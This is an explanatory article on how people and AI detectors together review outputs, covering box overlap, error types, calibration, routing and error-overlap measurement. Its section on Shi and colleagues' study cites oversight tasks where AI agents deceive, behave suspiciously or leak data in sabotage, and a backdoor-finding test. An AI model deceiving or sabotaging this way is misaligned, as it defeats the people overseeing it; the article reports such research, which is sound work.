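# Human–AI complementarity in detection-and-review pipelines

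## What a detection-and-review pipeline is

In a detection-and-review pipeline, a model called the detector marks things in its input, and people called reviewers check some or all of what it marked. The things may be cars in a street photograph, lesions in a medical scan, false statements in a text or flaws in a program. The detector predicts what each thing is and where it is. Reviewers accept, correct or reject those predictions, or add ones the detector missed. Organisations build these pipelines because marking everything by hand costs too much and because detectors make mistakes that somebody has to catch. When people and a model together do better than either would alone, researchers call this complementarity.

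### One image through the pipeline

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran photographs from KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, through a detector and then gave the results to people. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object defined by the coordinates of its top, left, bottom and right edges. It also outputs a class (one of seven, such as car, pedestrian or tram) and a class confidence, the model's score for what the object is. Unlike a standard detector, it also outputs a localization uncertainty, an estimate for each edge of how far it may lie from the true edge. For example, a car half hidden behind a van might be labeled "car" with a confidence of 0.94, and have an uncertainty of 2 pixels on the visible left edge and 15 pixels on the right edge, where the van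 covers it.

The next step is routing, which determines for each prediction whether the model's answer stands or a person decides. The simplest rule sends everything to a person; another common rule sends only predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold. The reviewer then accepts a box, drags its edges, changes its class, deletes it, or draws a new one around something the detector missed. Interfaces often allow only some of these actions. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues fixed the classes in advance and asked participants only to move and resize boxes, so their experiment did not test how reviewers handle a wrong class.

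The pipeline produces either a decision or a training label, a record of the right answer from which the next version of the detector learns. Mistakes in training labels therefore carry over into later detectors. Researchers also use labels as the ground truth for scoring people and models, though the labels can be poor. Before their experiment, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues relabelled the 97 KITTI images they used. They removed 41 of the original 566 boxes and added 430, for a total of 955. Nearly all the added boxes marked cars that were heavily hidden, small or cut off by the edge of the picture. Under the original labels, detecting one of those cars would have counted as a false alarm, unless KITTI's makers had marked the area as one to ignore.

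### Box overlap and the four kinds of error

The usual measure of whether a box is in the right place is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the true box is 200 pixels on each side and the detector's box extends 5 pixels beyond it on every side. The shared area is 200 × 200 = 40,000, the combined area is 210 × 210 = 44,100, and the IoU is 0.91. If the true box is only 40 pixels on each side, the same 5-pixel error gives an IoU of 1,600 / 2,500 = 0.64, so an error of a given size lowers the IoU much more for small objects.

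Researchers commonly count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. This standard is loose, since a box of exactly the right size can sit a third of its width to one side and still reach 0.5. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars, which allows a shift of about 18%. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) points out that the standard score treats all boxes above the threshold alike, whether they barely pass or match exactly.

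We can use IoU to sort a detector's mistakes into four kinds. A false alarm is a box with no object in it, or a second box on an object that already has one. A missed object has no box. A wrong class is a well-placed box with the wrong name, and a misplaced box has the right name but fits badly. *TIDE* (2020), a widely used toolbox for sorting detector errors, separates these using two IoU thresholds. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses a version in which a box is a false alarm if its IoU with every true box is below 0.1, and an IoU of 0.5 separates a misplaced box from a well-placed one. The toolbox has a separate category for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong place.

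A reviewer can usually spot a false alarm, such as a box around empty road, or a wrong class, such as a cyclist labelled "tram", at a glance. Wrong classes are harder to spot when they resemble the right ones. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked at least 11 people to name the object in each box, with one class already proposed, and compared a sample of the answers with answers given without a proposal. People leaned towards confirming the proposed class on everyday photographs, including kitchen items, but the effect was weak or absent on KITTI's street scenes.

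In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar et al., 2022), more than 70 participants were shown boxes that were too large or too small by a known amount. Most accepted the oversized boxes even at an IoU of 0.3, where the box covers more than three times the area it should and the usual scoring rule rejects it. They were much less tolerant of boxes that were too small and cut off part of the object. At an IoU of 0.9, many had no preference between too large and too small, presumably because the difference is hard to see.

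Reviewing is difficult even when the reviewer is asked a direct question. In *Best of both worlds* (2015), Russakovsky, Li and Fei-Fei measured how often paid online workers answered review questions correctly. Asked whether an image contained a given class, workers were right 87% of the time when it did and 98% when it did not. Asked whether a box fitted tightly around an object of that class, they were right 77% of the time when it did and 93% when it did not. They therefore rejected good boxes more often than they accepted bad ones. But each worker was asked about one box at a time, whereas someone reviewing a whole street scene has a dozen boxes and no such prompt. Russakovsky and colleagues also found it surprisingly hard to train people to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5.

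Missed objects take the most work to find. Reviewers can check a class or a position by looking at an existing box, but to find a missed object they have to search the whole image, as Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Workers in the 2015 experiments did this badly. When asked whether any object of a class still lacked a box, they answered correctly about three-quarters of the time, whether or not a box was missing.

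Human-made labels for public image collections show the same pattern. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) had crowds re-annotate four such collections and compared the result with the original labels. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original boxes, first for all objects and then only for objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80% of the annotators' votes agreed.

| Collection | Missing, all | Misplaced, all | Wrong class, all | Missing, large and clear | Misplaced, large and clear | Wrong class, large and clear |
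|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4 | 18.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Wrong class labels are rare in all four collections. Missing objects are the main problem overall, as Penquitt and colleagues say, but among large, clear objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing objects in three of the four. The KITTI figure for missing objects also includes areas that the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled.

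### The same pipeline for text

The same arrangement can be used on text instead of images. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built at Google DeepMind to check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. A fact-checking model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them and rates the sentence as accurate or not. When the model's confidence is low, people rate the sentence instead.

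Three of the four errors have a rough counterpart here. The model can flag a true sentence (a false alarm), pass a false one (a miss), or detect a problem but give it the wrong label, such as "disputed" for "inaccurate". The fourth, a misplaced box, has no counterpart in this experiment because Jain and colleagues gave the model one sentence at a time. A model that had to find the false passage in a long document could make a similar error by marking too much or too little text.

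### Calibration, discrimination and ambiguity

Most routing rules use a confidence score, which can be good in two separate ways. Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and used the share of the remaining answers that agreed with the majority as the score. If 40 of 50 valid answers are "accurate", the confidence is 0.80.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 200 sentences, it is calibrated if it gets 160 right and overconfident by 20 percentage points if it gets 120 right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and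 two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ranking by chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for picking out errors. A detector that draws 1,000 boxes, gives each a confidence of 70%, and is right on 700 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every box has the same score. A reviewer with time for 500 boxes can only pick at random and will see about 150 of the 300 errors. Suppose a second detector is also right on 700 boxes, but gives 500 boxes a confidence of 95% and is right on 475 of them, and gives the other 500 a confidence of 45% and is right on 225. It is just as well calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.80, and a reviewer who checks the 500 low-scoring boxes will see 275 of the 300 errors. Halving all of the second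 detector's scores would ruin its calibration but wouldn't change the ranking, so the reviewer would still check the same boxes.

Even a score with excellent discrimination can help find only the kinds of error it measures. A box with high class confidence may still have misplaced edges, and an object without a box has no score. In 2025 work on pedestrians in KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues used a second model to predict whether each of the detector's boxes was correct. This second model reached an AUROC of 0.91 with one detector and 0.99 with another. Yet the best available methods for finding errors in the pedestrian labels, including this one, missed up to 66% of those errors.

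Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty due to noise or ambiguity in the data. No detector can remove it by training on more data of the same kind, because the picture does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose five careful people all place the visible left edge of the car behind the van within 2 pixels of each other, but place its hidden right edge at pixels 410, 418, 425, 432 and 440. More photographs of half-hidden cars could teach a detector to expect a spread of about 30 pixels on the hidden side, but not where this particular car ends.

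Disagreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's collaborative behaviour, two annotators drew boxes around the same faces and hands. Their boxes had a mean IoU of 0.89 for children's faces, 0.66 for their left hands and 0.69 for their right hands. Part of that gap arises because the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. A detector that matched one annotator exactly would have a mean IoU below 0.7 on children's hands when scored against the other.

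### Complementarity

Two claims about these pipelines are easy to confuse. One is that people do better with the model than without it. The other is that people and model together do better than the better of the two alone, and only this is complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on errors over the same set of cases:

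L(team) < min{L(human), L(model)}

Suppose a reviewer alone makes 25 errors on 100 scans, the model alone makes 12, and the reviewer with the model's help makes 16. The help removes nine of the reviewer's errors, but the clinic would still do better to use the model alone. This happens in practice. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' output. It outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which human–AI teams frequently did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

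Their own pipeline met the stricter condition. On 1,918 sentences, accuracy was 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident and the model judged the rest.

The definition does not cover whether 1.6 percentage points justify the wages. Ferrario and colleagues list further limits. Computing complementarity requires knowing the right answers, so it describes past cases and gives no guidance on a current one. A bad reviewer and a bad model can achieve it if they perform slightly better together than either does alone, and an average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients or road users.

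### History

The practice of dividing work by comparing people with machines goes back to Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report by ten American psychologists, edited by Paul Fitts. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its list of 11 statements. Six cover what people do better, including perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and five cover what machines do better, such as repetitive work and deductive reasoning. Detectors now do the work of perceiving patterns of light, and the psychologists had warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. They also cautioned against having people watch over automatic equipment, since people grow bored and inattentive when little happens, as is the case when they review the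 output of a good detector. Later critics objected that people and computers have no fixed strengths to list, because each new machine changes what the people around it do well or badly. A more exact rule came from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule as abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and a human check a loss of 1, the classifier should hand over every case on which its chance of error is above 10%. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it stops being optimal when the estimates are off. In its basic form, it also assigns the same loss to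 every abstention, whether or not the person who then decides is any better at that case.

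## Measuring where people and the model each go wrong

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the model to get it right. To find out how often that happens, designers can draw a sample of cases whose right answers they trust, have people judge each one without seeing the model's output, run the model on the same sample, and record whether each was right.

### The two-by-two table

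Each case then falls into one of four cells: both were right, both were wrong, only the person was right, or only the model was right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases on which only the person was right the opportunity, since sending those cases to the person corrects an error. They call the share on which only the model was right the risk, since sending those cases to the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If H = 1 means that the person is right and A = 1 that the model is right, then

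Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0) (opportunity)

R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1) (risk)

An oracle is an imaginary router that picks the right source whenever there is one. No real router can be sure of matching it, because that would take knowing the answers in advance. The oracle is right wherever the model is right, and also on the opportunity cases:

O = Pr(A = 1) + Ω

It therefore beats the model by Ω. It beats the person by R, because the only cases the oracle gets right and the person gets wrong are those that only the model got right. Its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these margins:

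G = min{Ω, R}

No method that chooses between two finished answers can do better than the oracle. But when a person and a model exchange information, they can sometimes reach an answer that neither had proposed, as Ferrario and colleagues note, and so do better than the oracle.

In object detection, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as a case. One workable option is to treat each true object as a case and count a person or the model as right if they drew a box around it with the right class and a high enough IoU. Missed objects then count as errors, but false alarms need a separate count because they match no true object. People also have to draw their boxes on the bare image, which is slower than correcting the detector's boxes.

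### An example with 3,957 questions

Shi and colleagues filled in this table for 3,957 questions of the kind people face when they oversee AI systems, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. On each set of questions, a person worked either unaided or with a model's help, and the results here are for unaided work. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

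| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The model was right on 65.3% of the questions, and an oracle would be right on 78.0%, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. The routing methods that Shi and colleagues tried captured little of that gain. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead of Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2% and the risk was 14.2%.

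These figures depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted tasks that leave room for improvement, so they kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. That ruled out, for example, a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%. The opportunity cannot exceed the model's error rate, so a detector that is right on 95% of its cases leaves an opportunity of at most 5%.

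If people and Sonnet had erred independently, both would have been wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% of the questions, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. In fact both were wrong on 22.0%, presumably because some questions are hard for anyone. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed for comparing people with image classifiers, puts a number on this overlap. It takes the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

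κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the table above, the observed agreement is 49.8 + 22.0 = 71.8% and the expected agreement is 53.8%, so κ is 0.39. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two sources are equally accurate, κ is the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce that much overlap. People and Sonnet were nearly equally accurate, so their overlap is about what we would see if people had copied Sonnet's success or failure on 39% of the questions and answered the rest independently.

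Shi and colleagues report a closely related measure, the correlation φ between two records of right and wrong answers. On their 3,163 held-out test questions, φ was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. An oracle choosing between the two models would have been right on 74.9% of these questions, and one choosing between Sonnet and people would have been right on 79.1%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

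### How the opportunity varies by task

The next table covers the same test questions, with Sonnet as the model. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction from the accuracies Shi and colleagues report.

| Dataset and task | Questions | Model right | People right | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune: which of two chatbot replies did the user prefer? | 412 | 53.4% | 46.1% | 17.0% | 24.3% |
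| SHADE-Arena: is an AI agent behaving suspiciously? | 106 | 68.9% | about 61% | 16.0% | about 24% |
| Liar's Bench: is an AI's last message deceptive? | 371 | 46.6% | 46.9% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 238 | 49.2% | 39.9% | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| CulturalBench: which statements about a culture are true? | 1,227 | 72.8% | 71.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| FACTS: factual questions that need a web search | 240 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
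| SafeAgent: should a household robot do this task? | 511 | 78.3% | 84.7% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Diff-Aware: questions on bias and fairness | 58 | 84.5% | 37.9% | 6.9% | 53.5% |

The two datasets on deception and sabotage have some of the largest opportunities. The robot tasks have a moderate opportunity but a small gain, because people were better than Sonnet and even perfect routing would add only 3.6 points over asking people every time. On the fairness questions, Sonnet was right and people were wrong more than half the time, and the opportunity consists of just four questions.

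Designers can learn more from the cases where people and the model disagreed. Among robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused 2 that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. People would therefore be more useful checking the tasks Sonnet accepts than the ones it refuses. Among reports by a simulated trading agent, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, but Sonnet caught four deceptive ones that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

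Some of the potential gain from human review may be achievable without people. In CulturalBench, 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true statement. When Sonnet marked several statements as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23, but when it marked exactly one, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. Telling Sonnet that there is usually one true statement might remove many of its errors from marking several, more cheaply than a reviewer would.

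### Equal accuracy, different overlap

Overall accuracy cannot replace the table, because it does not determine how much the errors overlap. With people right on 62.5% of questions and the model on 65.3%, the opportunity could have been anything from 0 to 34.7%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes the same point about medicine. Suppose a clinician and two models are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases, so that accuracy alone does not distinguish the models. If the first model errs on the same 100 cases as the clinician, it can correct none of the clinician's errors, while the second can correct all of them if it errs only on cases the clinician gets right.

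An earlier experiment shows the effect of a wide accuracy gap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 952 test questions. The model answered 68.9% correctly and people 49.9%. An oracle that picked the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 77.8%, almost the same as in the later study. But people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions (the opportunity), and wrong where the model was right on 27.9% (the risk). A router that sent people questions at random would have lost about three right answers for each error it corrected.

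### A paired-error audit for clinics

Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital fill in the table with its own cases before adopting a language model. The clinician records a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, scores both against a standard chosen in advance, and counts the four kinds of case separately for each group of patients. It then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first round can measure only potential. In this setting the clinician's answer is the default, so the cases that Shi and colleagues count as risk are the ones where the model could help, which Amoei and colleagues call "rescue potential".

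In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs on 8.0%, only the model errs on 6.0%, and both err on 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. The observed 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%) is 2.1 times that. As an example threshold, they suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

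This threshold is hard to apply. By their own calculation, a pair with truly independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. The test also doesn't measure the possible gain. The pair in the example fails it, yet an oracle choosing between them would cut the error rate from the model's 7.5% to 1.5%. The test matters most to a hospital that wants to estimate how often both will fail by multiplying the two error rates. The opportunity and the risk are more informative for deciding whether a second reader could help at all. The audit is still only a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues knew of no hospital that had published such a table for its own cases.

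### Correlated errors in forecasting

Designers may want to have one model check another because a second model costs less than a reviewer. Forecasting research offers evidence on how much independent judgement this adds. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites earlier work in which the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

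Part of the 0.77 comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a blind spot, so the figure is not comparable with the 0.60 that Shi and colleagues found between Sonnet and Gemini. Their result has a parallel in medicine. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from the models' than the models' did from each other. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger but redundant one.

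Overlap matters even more to people who do not know how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person and a model who each estimate an unknown number θ. If the person knows exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, any new information from the model helps. If not, the person can still be sure of gaining when the two errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the model's estimates have at least some minimum covariance with the truth. When the errors may be positively correlated, a rule for combining the estimates is sure to help only if

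γ < δ × Var(x | θ) / Var(x)

Here x is the person's estimate, γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's estimate and the truth. The fraction is the share of variation in the person's estimates that is due to error. More overlap therefore requires a better model or a less accurate person, which Byun and Wilder see as a move from complementarity towards automation.

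Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and found that their errors were positively correlated, at 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, and 0.216 on the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. They then prompted the models to correct for human errors, argue a contrarian case or rely on different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, adding the model's forecasts to the people's reduced the mean squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00490. These people gain so little partly because they must allow for the worst case about the model, and designers can remove some of that uncertainty by filling in the two-by-two table.

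### What spoils the measurement

A wrong reference answer puts a case in the wrong cell. On a yes-or-no question that only the people got right, it makes an opportunity look like a risk. If both were right, it makes both look wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, so there could be nearly as many wrong labels as opportunity cases. They found one transcript labelled harmless even though the AI agent leaked data; the label seems to record whether the sabotage succeeded. In Attune, the users whose preferences serve as the right answers had seen earlier parts of the conversation that the raters had not seen.

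The people in the test also have to resemble the people who will do the work. Xu and colleagues hired members of the public, who were right on 44.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while the model was right on 68.2%. They warn that the results could be very different with experts. Testing a panel can instead overstate how accurate a single reviewer will be. In Shi and colleagues' test of cultural knowledge, three people voting together were right on 71.0% of questions, but individuals averaged 60.2%. A company that plans to assign one reviewer to each case should test reviewers individually.

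Uneven data handling can create spurious differences between groups. At one stage, Shi and colleagues had about seven answers per question from unaided people on one dataset and about three from people with a model's help. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the help appeared to reduce accuracy. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers from one of the groups with help. Test questions that appeared in the model's training data can also distort results, because they inflate the model's accuracy and hide part of the opportunity for complementarity. Xu and colleagues could not rule out this problem.

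Small samples give rough estimates. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 gives an estimate of 5 ± 4%, according to *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024). An opportunity of 12.7% has a margin of error of about 1 point when measured on 3,957 cases and about 4.6 points on 200. Overlap scores are noisier still. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval for κ spans about 0.2 even with 400 cases. They recommend repeatedly resampling the observed cases with replacement and recomputing κ each time to see how much it varies. They also warn that κ cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart, so a low value does not always mean that the two sources fail for different reasons.

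Related cases carry less information than independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 400 hand-labelled texts and a classifier that scores 90%. The margin of error is 4.3 points if each writer contributed 10 texts and 9.3 points if each contributed 50. Boxes in the same photograph are similarly related, so 400 boxes from 40 photographs are likely to give a better estimate than 400 from 8.

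Finally, the table is misleading if either side has seen the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model answered either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Models influence people too. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people who had a model's help corrected fewer of its errors. Reference labels can have the same problem. If annotators made them by correcting the detector's boxes, any mistake they missed will count as correct for the detector.

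### The objection to complementarity as a standard

Even a carefully measured gain may be the wrong goal. Ferrario and colleagues object that it is only relative, is known only afterwards and leaves out cost. They would keep the measure but use it differently, drawing on computational reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which we are justified in accepting a result if the process that produced it usually gives adequate results for that task. A record of complementarity is then one piece of evidence that a particular way of combining people and a model is reliable, and a patient who cannot check a diagnosis could reasonably give weight to it.

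Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a model never errs, no team can beat it, yet a person who always accepts its answers is perfectly reliable. Other evidence also matters, including tests under real conditions, staff training, and error monitoring after updates. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

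To include cost, they subtract it from the gain:

net gain = Δ − λc

The net gain from collaboration is Δ − λc, where Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better source alone, c is the cost of the collaboration, and λ is the smallest reduction in error that an institution will accept per unit of cost. In the fact-checking pipeline of Jain and colleagues, sending 280 sentences to people produced about 31 more right answers than the model alone, or one for every nine sentences reviewed. If the institution demands at least one corrected error per ten sentences (λ = 0.1), the net gain is 31 − 28 = 3 errors. If it demands one per five (λ = 0.2), the net gain is 31 − 56 = −25, so the review is not worthwhile. The formula makes this judgement explicit, but the institution still has to choose λ based on how much harm an error does and how scarce reviewers are.

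Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares voices in recorded robbery calls with suspects' voices. The examiner and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so combining their judgements improves results only slightly. Each extra round of comparison takes a scarce expert's time and delays other cases. The expert must also document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. The laboratory welcomes a gain that takes little extra work but does not try to maximise it. It relies mainly on validated limits for the software, peer review and regular tests of its examiners.

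## Why detectors misplace boxes in ambiguous cases

Counting errors shows how much a reviewer could add, but choosing which boxes to send for review also requires some idea of why they are wrong. Detectors tend to misplace boxes where an object's edge is unclear in the image. They can learn to estimate the likely size of these errors, but that estimate does not show whether a person would place the box better.

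### From an unclear edge to a misplaced box

When a van hides the rear of a car, the pixels where the car ends show the van. Blur spreads an edge over several pixels. A distant object covers few pixels, so each one is a larger share of its width; on a car 20 pixels wide, one pixel is 5%. *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) shows a train whose left end is hidden behind a tree, so it is unclear where its box should begin. Partly hidden and small objects are common. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a Google collection of 1.9 million photographs with boxes. Annotators marked 66% of the boxes in its training set as partly hidden and 25% as cut off by the edge of the picture, and 43% of the boxes cover less than 1% of the image.

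Annotators still have to mark an edge when they can't see it. In the earlier example, five careful people placed the hidden edge of a car at pixels 410, 418, 425, 432 and 440. A training set usually holds one label per object, so the detector is trained on many similar cars, each with one such label. Standard training penalises roughly the squared distance between the predicted edge and the label, so the prediction with the lowest average penalty is the mean of the labels, here 425. Even this best prediction will typically miss any single label by about 10 pixels.

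The mean is a poor answer when annotators follow different rules. If half of them end the box at the last visible part of the car, at pixel 400, and half end it where they estimate the hidden end is, at pixel 460, the detector learns to put the edge at 430, which neither group would choose. Even when all annotators follow the same rule, the detector may have to guess. Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, trained a detector on EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes whose annotators estimate the full extent of partly hidden pedestrians. A detector trained on these labels has to guess the width and height of bodies that are only partly visible.

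Averaging also cancels careless mistakes that point in different directions, though it cannot remove a mistake that all annotators share. On the 97 KITTI images that Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues relabelled for their 2026 experiment, KITTI's own labels had a mean IoU of 0.847 with the new ones. A detector trained on KITTI's labels did slightly better, at 0.869. Averaging is a plausible reason, but the two figures may not cover exactly the same objects.

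A detector's class confidence gives little indication that a box is misplaced, because the detector computes class and position as separate outputs. It may be able to identify an object from a wheel or a face, but it needs all four edges to place the box. He et al. describe two boxes on the same train, one with a class score of 0.99 and the other with 0.35. The higher-scoring box had a misplaced left edge, and the detector's estimate of that box's position was less certain than its estimate for the other. Detectors usually produce several overlapping boxes per object and keep the one with the highest class score, so they can discard a better-placed box.

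He and colleagues changed this step so that the detector shifts the box it keeps towards its neighbours, giving more weight to those that overlap it closely and have a low estimated position error. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The score rose from 49.0 to 49.1 when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count, and from 28.5 to 30.4 when it needed 0.75. The change placed the boxes better but had almost no effect on which objects the detector found.

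Finally, IoU punishes the same error more heavily on small objects. Suppose a square box of side s has the right size but sits d pixels too far to one side. The shared area is s(s − d). The combined area is the sum of the two squares minus the shared part, 2s² − s(s − d) = s(s + d). Therefore

IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

Shifting a square box 4 pixels along one axis gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 96/104 = 0.92 when the side is 100 pixels, but 16/24 = 0.67 when it is 20. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, so the large box would pass and the small one would fail. The IoU depends only on the ratio of the shift to the side length, and an IoU of 0.9 allows a shift of about 5% of the side. That is 5 pixels for the large box and 1 pixel for the small one, and placing a box to within 1 pixel is also hard for a reviewer using a mouse.

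### How closely people agree

Comparing boxes that two people drew around the same object shows how much of a detector's error could come from the labels.

| Boxes compared | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, both drawn by hand | 0.88 |
| Open Images, both drawn by hand | 0.87 |
| Open Images, one accepted from a detector and one drawn by hand | 0.77 |
| ChildGaze, children's faces | 0.89 |
| ChildGaze, adults' left and right hands | 0.84 and 0.87 |
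| ChildGaze, children's left and right hands | 0.66 and 0.69 |

The Open Images figure of 0.87 comes from 50,000 randomly chosen boxes that annotators redrew without seeing the originals. The annotators clicked on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of each object, and had qualified by reaching an IoU above 0.84 on 800 practice boxes. *The Open Images Dataset V4* attributes the small gap between this figure and PASCAL's mainly to smaller objects. By the formula above, an IoU of 0.87 corresponds to shifting a square box by 7% of its side, and an IoU of 0.66 corresponds to shifting it by 20%.

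The two annotators in *ChildGaze* almost always agreed on whether a hand was present but often disagreed about its edges. Only 65% of their box pairs for children's left hands and 63% for right hands reached an IoU of 0.5. By that usual standard, more than a third of one annotator's boxes would count as wrong if the other's were the reference. Besides the small size of hands, *ChildGaze* points to fast movement, partial occlusion and contact with objects as causes. The figures come from only three video segments, and software carried boxes from one frame to the next, so a single difference of judgement may recur in many frames.

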